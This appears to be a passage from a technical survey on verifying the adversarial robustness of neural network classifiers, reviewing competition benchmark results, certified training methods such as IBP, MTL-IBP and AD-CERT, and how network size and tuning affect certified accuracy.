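α,β-CROWN's proofs for that network took about 1.1 seconds for each of 19 images and 1.9 seconds for the other one. SuperSimple proved the same 19, so training had made the network easy to verify with hardly any splitting of neurons. For the undecided network, even the best tools found neither a proof nor a counterexample on 19 images. The network may or may not be robust on those images, and a longer time limit might have settled some of them.

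The other 120 instances contribute less to the comparison because most of these networks weren't robust at the tested radius, so there was little to prove. The tools found counterexamples for 108 instances, usually in under a second, proved six robust, and left six unsolved. The six proved instances are again all third in their group.

### What size contributes

Six of the competition's benchmarks show how little the parameter count alone predicts. The last column gives the results of α,β-CROWN.

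| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can change | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | about 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| CORA | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds | 152 of 180 |
| Challenging Certified Training | from about 17 million | 3,072 or more | 6 minutes | 38 of 60 |
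| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | one pixel to the whole image | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The networks that α,β-CROWN solved completely include the largest in the table. The TLL networks have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input box into small pieces. Some of the VGG-16 properties let the attacker change just one pixel, which probably leaves most neurons stable. Both are easier to verify despite the size of the networks because the attacker can change only a few inputs, whereas the usual ℓ∞ attack on an image classifier can change every pixel.

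The safeNLP benchmark is the best evidence that a sufficiently small network can be verified without certified training. Its two networks classify sentences that a language model has encoded as numbers. Each has 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. The developers trained them adversarially on inputs found by PGD and selected the instances at random. The property to verify is that the network correctly classifies every point in a box around a sentence and its reworded versions. α,β-CROWN settled every instance within 20 seconds, proving the property for 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. SuperSimple proved only 161 of the 418, so many of these problems needed more than a single linear bound.

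The networks were therefore easy to verify but often not robust, since 61% of the instances had a counterexample. A network's small size lets a developer check whether it is robust, but a developer who finds a counterexample would still have to train the network differently or accept a smaller box.

SAT ReLU tests the theoretical worst case directly. Each network encodes a random 3-SAT formula, like the constructions in the NP-completeness proofs, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. The largest networks have 700 ReLUs in one hidden layer. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 instances, half of which required a proof that the formula had no solution. PyRAT found only 39 of those 50 proofs, and NNV found none. NP-hardness therefore didn't prevent the best tools from solving every instance at this size, although they could still fail on much larger or more carefully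 chosen formulas. α,β-CROWN also solved all 186 instances for the 45 small ACAS Xu networks, most in about two seconds or less.

Relusplitter deliberately makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them to compute the same function with fewer stable neurons. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks with 13,000 to 625,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 instances, 96 of them with proofs, while SuperSimple found only 28 of those proofs. Because the rewriting preserves the function, it also preserves robustness, so any added difficulty comes from how the network represents the function.

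### CNN-7 on complete test sets

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an IBP loss. Before selecting instances for the competition, the benchmark's developer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first five columns show the results that Ladner and colleagues report. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest robust accuracy the network could have.

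| Data set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 35.92% |
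| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 32.36% |

TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (4.99%) timed out. The verifier settled the other 95%, even though the standard CNN-7 has more than 100 times as many hidden neurons as the CORA networks. A network of this size would normally be too large to verify without training that makes bounds tight.

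The timeout rate includes misclassified images, which take almost no time to settle because each is its own counterexample. The rate is therefore lower than it would be if it covered only images that need a proof. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, timeouts make up 7.9% of the correctly classified images for the standard network and 16.8% for the wide one.

At this radius, the wide network had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one. It also had lower certified accuracy, but this doesn't establish that it is less robust. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28%, if none of the inputs that timed out are robust, to 74.61%, if all of them are. The standard network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, which falls entirely within that range.

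Width made almost no difference at 8/255, where both networks timed out on about 1.3% of images. These networks were trained separately from those at 2/255, for the larger radius, and had much lower standard accuracy. Their training probably put more weight on tight bounds, which would explain why they were easier to verify, even though a larger radius should make a given network harder to verify. The results at 2/255 don't isolate the effect of width either, since the wide network also had higher standard accuracy, perhaps because its training put less weight on tight bounds.

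### The price of a long time limit

The 2,994 timeouts alone used 832 hours of computation, or almost five weeks if one machine runs them one at a time. The standard CNN-7 at 2/255 had 658 timeouts, which took 183 hours. A limit of 100 seconds would reduce that to 18 hours, but the verifier would miss every proof and counterexample that takes between 100 and 1,000 seconds to find.

A manufacturer that needs to certify one finished network can probably wait this long. It can also divide the test images among several machines, because each image can be verified separately. The time is a much bigger problem during development, when researchers may train hundreds of networks to find good settings for a method. Kaulen and colleagues point out that the systematic search in *CTBENCH* required up to 250 evaluations. At 183 hours of timeouts per network, verifying 250 networks would take more than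 five years on one machine.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore consider it infeasible to run a complete verifier on every candidate. They guide the search with the certified accuracy from a fast incomplete verifier and use complete verification for the final assessment. This risks rejecting a network that scores worse under the fast verifier but better under complete verification. If the networks were small enough for quick complete verification, developers could avoid this risk by using the exact certified accuracy throughout the search.

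### Why competition scores aren't typical success rates

On the complete test sets, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of queries about the six MTL-IBP networks. In the competition, it solved only 38 of the 60 instances drawn from the same networks, or 63%. Most of the difference comes from the selection. The benchmark's developer sorted the test images by how long α,β-CROWN had needed and chose ten for each network:

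| Time needed in the first run | Instances per network |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 seconds | 2 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 3 |
| Timed out | 3 |

Timeouts therefore make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original queries. The competition's time limits also averaged six minutes instead of nearly 17. Of the 22 instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, Vibecheck solved one, and no tool solved the other 21. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

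Other benchmarks leave out easy cases in different ways. For CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the developers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. They kept some images with known adversarial examples (about 18% of the total) to catch tools that claim false proofs. For a benchmark of small vision transformers, another type of image classifier, they removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and images on which a PGD attack succeeded. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 61.5% of the transformer instances. Because of this filtering, these rates don't estimate how often it would succeed on an ordinary test image.

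Suppose fast bounds certify 60 out of 100 images and an attack finds adversarial examples for another 20. If a benchmark contains only the remaining 20 images and a verifier solves 12 of them, the verifier's success rate is 60%, although 92 of the original 100 images now have an answer. Leaving out the images with known adversarial examples can also hide a network's lack of robustness.

These selections suit the competition's purpose, because instances that every tool can solve wouldn't show which tools are better. A developer who wants to know whether a particular embedded network can be verified needs results on a random sample of the test set or all of it, with the time limit and the number of timeouts stated.

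## Experiments on the accuracy cost of a certified radius

On handwritten digits, a CNN-7 network's standard accuracy is less than one percentage point lower with certified training than with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it is 7 to 9 points lower at a radius of 2/255 and 20 to 26 points lower at 8/255. With certified training, developers can certify about 65% of the photographs at the smaller radius and 36% at the larger one.

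### How small the changes are

A change of 2/255 is less than 1% of the range from black to white, and most people would not notice it. A change of 8/255 is about 3% of the range, so a mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. Certificates at these radii do not cover much larger changes, such as those a cloud passing in front of the sun can cause in a photograph.

The usual radii for MNIST digits are far larger. At a radius of 0.3, a black pixel can become 30% as bright as white, and a white pixel can fall to 70%. Every black pixel is still darker than every white one, which probably explains why networks can tolerate such a large radius. Photographs lack this clear separation, and the details that distinguish a cat from a dog can be faint.

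### Five training methods on one network

The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in per cent, for CNN-7 trained with each of five methods. The IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP rows come from *CTBENCH*, the CC-DIST row from De Palma, and the AD-CERT row from Melis and colleagues, who assembled the comparison. The comparison has no MNIST results for CC-DIST.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
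|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | – | – | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 99.25 / 98.53 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

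On MNIST, the choice of method hardly matters. Certified accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points at either radius.

At 2/255, the methods that combine IBP with an attack certify 8 to 9 percentage points more of the images than plain IBP, and their standard accuracy is at least 10 points higher.

At 8/255, the same methods improve standard accuracy by up to 6.6 points but barely improve certified accuracy, which ranges from 35.28% to 35.84%. Certified accuracy can vary as much between runs of a single method. De Palma trained CC-DIST six times at this radius and obtained a mean certified accuracy of 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.50 points. The 35.52% in the table comes from his first run. Over three runs each, Melis and colleagues measured 35.78 ± 0.15% for AD-CERT and 35.05 ± 0.90% for MTL-IBP. AD-CERT's small lead may therefore be real.

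All accuracies are lower on TinyImageNet because it has 200 classes, but the newer methods improve on IBP by a wide margin. De Palma also tested CC-DIST on a version of the much larger ImageNet, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, the network classified 28.62% of the pictures correctly on average, and the verifier certified 14.12%.

The settings for AD-CERT suggest why the larger radius reduces accuracy so much more. Melis and colleagues gave the IBP bound a weight α of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. A larger radius widens every neuron's range, so training has to give more weight to keeping the bounds tight, which leaves less freedom to fit the images. When they reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005 in a separate test on TinyImageNet, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply as the network became too hard to verify.

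### Compared with ordinary and adversarial training

Melis and colleagues trained one CNN-7 network to imitate a robust teacher on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, with no attack or bound in its loss. Its standard accuracy of 89.89% gives a rough idea of what CNN-7 can reach without certified training. Ordinary training on the correct labels would probably give a similar result. AD-CERT's standard accuracy is about 11 points lower than this network's at 2/255 and 36 points lower at 8/255.

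But the imitating network is far less robust. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, reduced its accuracy to 30.72% at 2/255. An ordinary network would probably do even worse, because it would have no robust teacher.

Adversarial training is a fairer comparison, since it also aims for robustness. Melis and colleagues measured AD-CERT's adversarially trained teachers and their certified students:

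| Data set and radius | Standard accuracy, teacher | Standard accuracy, student | Under attack, teacher | Under attack, student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.83% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
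| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10, certified training lowers standard accuracy much more than accuracy under attack. At a radius of 2/255, the student loses 9.5 points on unperturbed images but only 4 points under attack. The larger loss on ordinary inputs matters for a device that attackers rarely target.

The loss of 19.9 points at 8/255 depends on the teacher used for comparison. The table uses a teacher with 73.55% standard accuracy, trained for 30 passes through the data, but elsewhere the same paper reports one with 78.95%, trained for 240 passes. These are the least and most accurate of the four teachers Melis and colleagues tried, yet every AD-CERT student ended up between 53.17% and 53.90%. The loss is therefore between 20 and 26 points, and the table shows the smallest one.

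De Palma made the same comparison for CC-DIST. Standard accuracy fell from 88.23% to 81.55% at 2/255, from 78.16% to 55.13% at 8/255, and from 47.18% to 43.78% on TinyImageNet. On the small version of ImageNet, it fell from 40.30% to 28.17%, so a radius of 1/255 can reduce accuracy substantially on a harder dataset.

In return, the developer gets proofs that adversarial training rarely provides. De Palma ran an exact verifier on each teacher, using the first 500 test images and a limit of 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2% of the images at 2/255, none at 8/255 and 17.4% on TinyImageNet. The CC-DIST students reached 64.4%, 35.8% and 32.6% on the same images.

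Melis and colleagues estimated that all their teachers had a certified accuracy of about zero, but they tested only ten images per teacher. A verifier that can certify 17.4% of images would certify none of ten randomly chosen ones about 15% of the time. Their TinyImageNet teacher may therefore be more verifiable than this test suggests.

### The gap between attacks and proofs

Between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack lie the images that neither the verifier nor the attack could settle. The AD-CERT results show how large this group is in each test set of 10,000 images:

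| Data set and radius | Misclassified | Correct, but attack succeeds | Unsettled | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 75 | 70 | 2 | 9,853 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 115 | 421 | 66 | 9,398 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,079 | 1,082 | 331 | 6,508 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4,631 | 1,700 | 85 | 3,584 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 5,994 | 892 | 295 | 2,819 |

The number of unsettled images limits how much a better verifier could raise certified accuracy. At 8/255, there are only 85, so even a perfect verifier could not raise it above 36.69%. The low certified accuracy is almost entirely due to the network, which misclassifies nearly half of the images before any attack. At 2/255, a perfect verifier could add up to 3.3 points, depending on how many of the 331 unsettled images the network is robust on.

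For adversarially trained networks, the gap between the two measures is too wide to give a useful estimate of true robustness. De Palma's teacher at 2/255 withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of the test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of its sample. The true share of robust images could be close to either figure. For the AD-CERT student at the same radius, the verifier certified 95% of the images that survived AutoAttack, so the images that survived were usually robust. However, that student's training made it easy to verify, and we can't assume that AutoAttack is as reliable on networks without such training.

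The gap can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST with the same teacher, the same software and mostly the same settings. At 2/255, the results were:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CC-DIST | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |

AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy, but CC-DIST may be the more robust network. CC-DIST's true robust accuracy is between 59.80% and 69.97%, and AD-CERT's is between 65.20% and 68.38%. A manufacturer that needs proofs would still choose AD-CERT. The comparison may be unfair to CC-DIST, because CC-DIST was trained with settings chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's version reached 64.60% certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning could narrow the difference.

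### Comparing methods by their Pareto fronts

A method's standard and certified accuracy also depend on settings such as α, which can trade one for the other. If each method is reported at only one setting, one may look better than another only because its developer chose a different balance.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts of standard and certified accuracy. A network is on the front if no other network in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. For example, a network with 80% standard and 64% certified accuracy excludes one with 79% and 63%, but not one with 82% and 62%.

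The experiments covered IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP. Each method was tuned on each benchmark with three automatic searches of 100 trials each. Each trial trained a CNN-7 with different settings, including the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the weights in the loss. The search used a statistical model of the earlier results to choose the next settings.

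Kaulen and colleagues scored every trial with fast incomplete verifiers, then ran α,β-CROWN on the networks along the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If the front had more than five networks, they grouped those with nearly identical scores and verified one from each group.

The table shows the two ends of each front. For each benchmark, the first column gives the network with the highest standard accuracy, and the second gives the one with the highest certified accuracy. As before, each entry lists standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent.

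| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: standard | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: standard | CIFAR-10, 8/255: certified | TinyImageNet: standard | TinyImageNet: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
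| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Tuning helped the older methods, but how far they caught up with MTL-IBP depends on the benchmark. At 2/255, *CTBENCH* had reported 67.60% standard and 57.11% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP. The new search found a network with 76.33% and 60.94%, which cut the gap in certified accuracy to MTL-IBP from 7.3 to 3.7 points. Plain IBP gained 1.7 points of standard accuracy, but its certified accuracy stayed at 55.99%, almost 9 points behind MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained more certified accuracy from tuning than either older method, so its lead grew.

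The older methods improved partly because of κ, the weight of the ordinary loss in IBP and CROWN-IBP training. Later researchers had stopped using it and trained on the bound alone. The best CIFAR-10 settings in the new search still had more than half of the weight on the ordinary loss at the end of training.

At 8/255, the highest certified accuracies of the four methods are close, ranging from 34.78% to 35.74%. IBP and CROWN-IBP are the better choices for a developer who cares more about standard accuracy. Shi and colleagues had already reached 34.97% with IBP in 2021, so the best result in this search improves on that by less than one percentage point. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. They found a similar plateau on MNIST at 0.3, where tuned IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, about the same as AD-CERT.

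At smaller radii, the better tuning matters as much as the newer training methods. On TinyImageNet, tuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% of images, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT, at nearly the same standard accuracy. The distillation methods might also improve with equally thorough tuning. CNN-7 can probably do better than these fronts at 2/255, since the competition network, with 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy, beats every CNN-7 in the two tables on both measures.

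At 8/255, the fast verifiers ranked the networks on each front almost as the exact verifier did, with rank correlations of at least 0.84, where 1 means the same order. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed good networks. Shortening the time limit on exact verification did much less harm. On CIFAR-10, exact verification with a limit of 100 seconds found nearly the same fronts as with 1,000 seconds, and the shorter limit cut total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

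### Tuning on the test set

A test set is supposed to measure how well a finished network handles new inputs. If a developer also uses it to choose the settings, part of the network's score may come from settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues say this practice seems to be common in certified training, and they followed it in their main experiments so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

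If a network's true certified accuracy is 64%, the result on 10,000 random test images will typically be off by about half a point. If we test 300 such networks and their errors are independent, the best result will overstate that network's accuracy by about 1.4 points. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, so the errors in their results are not independent and the overstatement is probably smaller.

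To test for this inflation, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set, a random 20% of the training images that they used only for choosing settings. They then measured the selected networks on the test set. At 2/255, every network selected this way was worse than at least one from the original search, and at 8/255 almost every one was. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. Setting aside the validation images may also have left less data for training, which could explain part of the drop.

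The search also trained each configuration only once, so a configuration could reach the front through an unusually good run. When Kaulen and colleagues trained the selected configurations with three random seeds, some were no longer on the front. The largest standard deviation between seeds was 0.5 points, and they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant. By that standard, most of the differences in certified accuracy at 8/255 are insignificant.

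A manufacturer should therefore expect somewhat lower accuracy on new images than the tables in this section suggest, even if those images resemble the test images. This overestimate does not invalidate the certificates.

### SortNet and the limit at 8/255

SortNet, which does not use ReLUs, has exceeded the plateau at 8/255, so the difficulty of CIFAR-10 at this radius does not fully explain the plateau. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has a standard accuracy of 54.84% and a certified accuracy of 40.39%, which is 4.6 points higher than AD-CERT's. A better verifier could not close this gap, because SortNet's certified accuracy is also higher than AD-CERT's accuracy under attack, 36.69%.

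SortNet is 1-Lipschitz, which here means that changing each input value by at most ε changes each class score by at most ε. It gets this property from neurons that measure ℓ∞ distances. The simplest such neuron outputs the largest absolute difference between an input value and the corresponding weight. If each input value changes by at most ε, each difference changes by at most ε, and so does the largest one. Stacking layers of these neurons preserves the property.

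An attacker can therefore lower the true class's score by at most ε and raise another class's score by at most ε, so the margin between them can fall by at most 2ε. If every margin at the original input is greater than 2ε, or about 0.063 at a radius of 8/255, the network is robust at that input. Checking this takes one ordinary prediction, with no splitting into cases.

De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at this radius. SortNet's result is consistent with that but doesn't rule out better ReLU networks. The adversarially trained CNN-7 withstood AutoAttack on 41.99% of the images at 8/255, and it may be robust on many of them even though verifiers can't prove it. The approximation theorem by Baader and colleagues also allows for better ReLU networks, so the obstacle could be the training methods or the size of CNN-7.

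SortNet's advantage is limited to this one benchmark. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it certifies 56.94% of the images, 8 points below AD-CERT, and its standard accuracy of 67.72% is about the same as plain IBP's. On TinyImageNet, it certifies 18.18%, less than any of the five CNN-7 methods. Melis and colleagues point out that networks of this kind have non-smooth functions and sparse gradients, and leave open how practical such networks are for certified training.

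## Experiments that vary the size of the network

CNN-7, the network used for most of the results above, has 17.2 million parameters, far too many for a typical microcontroller. Larger networks usually have higher certified accuracy, though each increase in size adds less. The smallest network in a size comparison that used current training methods still has 4.3 million parameters, so we have to rely on older results from smaller networks to estimate what certified training loses at microcontroller size.

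### Small, medium and large in 2018

Gowal and colleagues trained convolutional networks of three sizes in their IBP experiments. They give the sizes for CIFAR-10. The MNIST counts in the table follow from the layer sizes and are lower because MNIST images are smaller, so the first dense layer has fewer inputs.

| Model | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons, CIFAR-10 | Parameters, CIFAR-10 | Parameters, MNIST |
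|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 convolutional, 1 dense | 8,300 | 471,000 | 330,000 |
| Medium | 4 convolutional, 2 dense | 47,000 | 1.2 million | 893,000 |
| Large | 5 convolutional, 1 dense | 230,000 | 17 million | 13 million |

The large model has the same layers as CNN-7, without batch normalisation. At one byte per parameter, the small and medium models would fit in the 2 MB of flash memory on the MLPerf Tiny board.

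The same paper compares IBP with an older certified training method by Wong and colleagues, which uses linear relaxations. Gowal and colleagues could not scale the older method beyond the medium model, so its results come from networks with at most 1.2 million parameters. The IBP results can come from any of the three sizes. Each entry gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent, converted from the published error rates. A mixed-integer solver verified both sets of networks.

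| Data set and radius | Linear relaxation, small or medium | IBP, any size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.92 / 96.99 | 98.94 / 97.77 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 96.78 / 92.73 | 98.34 / 95.52 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 86.48 / 73.08 | 98.34 / 91.95 |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 81.90 / 62.04 | 85.18 / 62.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 63.99 / 50.04 | 70.16 / 50.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 28.97 / 20.79 | 49.49 / 32.04 |

At the smallest radius for each data set, the smaller networks certified almost as many images as the best IBP network. On CIFAR-10 they matched it, although their standard accuracy was 6 points lower. A better training method might have produced better results with the same layers, so these figures are a lower bound on what a small network can achieve.

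The smaller networks are far behind at the larger radii, probably mostly because linear relaxations train poorly there. Their size can't be the main reason, since the four-layer networks trained with IBP in the section on bounds have the same depth as the small model and certified 89.32% on MNIST at 0.3 and 26.66% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Zhang and colleagues asked the IBP researchers about the 8/255 result and reported that the training loss included an extra adversarial term, and that certified accuracy without it was 27.09%.

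Larger networks didn't help every method. After adversarial training on MNIST, the large model was less robust to attacks than the medium one, probably because it overfitted the training images.

The small model was easy to verify exactly, even with 2018 solvers. For the version trained with linear relaxations, with a limit of ten minutes per image, the solver timed out on 3 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits at a radius of 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3. Even at 0.3, timeouts could have lowered the model's certified accuracy by at most 0.58 percentage points.

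### Four layers against the large model

In the CROWN-IBP experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained networks of the same three sizes, and the large model performed best in every setting. The next table compares the certified accuracy of their large model with that of the four-layer networks from the section on bounds. The figures for the large model are the best results from three schedules for κ, the weight of the ordinary loss.

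| Data set and radius | Four layers, IBP | Large, IBP | Large, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.17% | 97.25% | 97.76% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 92.63% | 95.25% | 95.87% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.32% | 91.53% | 92.98% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 83.24% | 85.20% | 87.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 41.25% | 44.81% | 53.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.66% | 29.19% | 33.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | – | 21.88% | 23.20% |

With IBP training, the large model certified 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points more than the four-layer networks, a modest gain for so many more neurons. The two sets of networks may have had different training settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison. At 2/255, changing the training method made more difference than changing the size, with a gain of 9 points. Part of that gain may come from verification, since only the CROWN-IBP network was verified with the tighter CROWN-IBP bound.

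Zhang and colleagues also found that the advantage of CROWN-IBP over IBP was greatest for large models and large radii. CNN-7 is a large network, so any gain measured on it in the previous section may shrink on a small one.

A further experiment tested how reliably a wider range of small and medium networks train, using 18 architectures for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10, with several schedule lengths and settings of κ. IBP failed to converge on some architectures when ε rose quickly and the loss contained only the IBP bound. CROWN-IBP was more reliable and had better results across the schedule lengths. A poor result from a single training run of a small network may therefore be due to failed training rather than too little capacity.

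### Why wide and deep networks have looser intervals

A larger network can represent more functions, but its interval bounds start out looser. We can measure tightness as the width of the true output range divided by the width of the interval range, so a value of 1 means the interval is exact. In the earlier example of repeated matrix multiplication, the tightness was 0.5 after two multiplications and about 0.03 after ten.

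For a network without ReLUs and with random weights, we can calculate how tightness depends on size. Suppose n hidden neurons connect one input value to one output. The true effect of the input on the output is

v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

where wₖ is the weight into hidden neuron k and vₖ the weight out of it. The terms have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows with √n. IBP adds the absolute values of the terms, and that total grows with n. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, the tightness for large n is about

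√(π/(2n)) ≈ 1.25/√n

Every further hidden layer of n neurons multiplies the tightness by the same factor. Some values are:

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.078 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.004 |

Extra depth loosens intervals much faster than extra width. Making the layer four times as wide halves the tightness, while adding a second layer of 64 neurons divides it by more than six. This calculation applies only before training, because training can change the weights so that fewer terms cancel.

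Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, tested such predictions on ReLU networks before and after training, using a measure called local tightness. In one experiment, they used IBP to train versions of CNN-7 at 0.5 to 16 times the standard width. As the width increased, the bounds gradually loosened, but the share of training images that IBP could certify kept rising, though by less each time. Widening also improved certified accuracy in all the settings they compared. They suggest that a wider network needs less regularisation than a deeper one to make up for its looser bounds.

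Certified accuracy rose on the training images themselves, so capacity seems to limit IBP training even at 17 million parameters. If the standard CNN-7 already had enough capacity, extra neurons should not have helped it fit images it had seen many times. The gains shrank as the network widened, which suggests that each halving of width would lose more accuracy than the one before. This is an extrapolation, because the narrowest network tested still has about 8.5 million parameters.

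Computing IBP's interval bounds is like running a second ReLU network, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and this may explain why certified training needs so much capacity. The second network has the same depth as the original, and its weights are derived from the original's. Its inputs are two versions of the image, with every value lowered by ε in one and raised by ε in the other. It classifies the image correctly only if IBP can certify the image. If training also includes the ordinary loss, a single set of weights has to make both networks accurate. An ordinary classifier can use large positive and negative weights whose effects cancel, but in the second network those effects add up.

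### From CNN5 to a wide CNN-7

Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search for the best trade-offs with four other architectures, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Two of them, CNN5 and CNN9, are shallower and deeper versions of CNN-7. The other two are narrow and wide versions, with half and twice as many channels in each convolution. This CNN5 has about ten times as many parameters as the CNN5 in the first section.

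The layers determine the parameter and neuron counts in the table. Tuning time is the total for the 300 training runs with MTL-IBP, and verification time is the average per test image for the networks on each method's Pareto front.

| Network | Parameters | Hidden neurons | Tuning, MTL-IBP | Verification, IBP | Verification, SABR | Verification, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 4.3 million | 90,624 | 114 hours | 2.2 s | 10.6 s | 9.3 s |
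| Narrow CNN-7 | 8.5 million | 115,200 | 182 hours | 2.5 s | 14.0 s | 16.6 s |
| CNN-7 | 17.2 million | 229,888 | 237 hours | 7.4 s* | 52.0 s* | 47.4 s* |
| Wide CNN-7 | 35.2 million | 459,264 | 409 hours | 4.7 s | 21.4 s | 14.0 s |
| CNN9 | – | – | 340 hours | 4.0 s | 18.9 s | 13.6 s |

\* Time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The limit for the other networks was 300 seconds.

The wide CNN-7 had very strong trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy across the whole range, which agrees with the earlier finding by Mao and colleagues, who recommended this architecture. But some networks with other architectures were also on the combined front, meaning that no other network trained with the same method beat them on both measures. With MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP, one CNN5 network was on the front for each method. With SABR, standard CNN-7 networks made up more than half of the front, mostly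 at the end with high certified accuracy. With plain IBP, one standard CNN-7 was on the front, with a trade-off similar to that of the wide networks.

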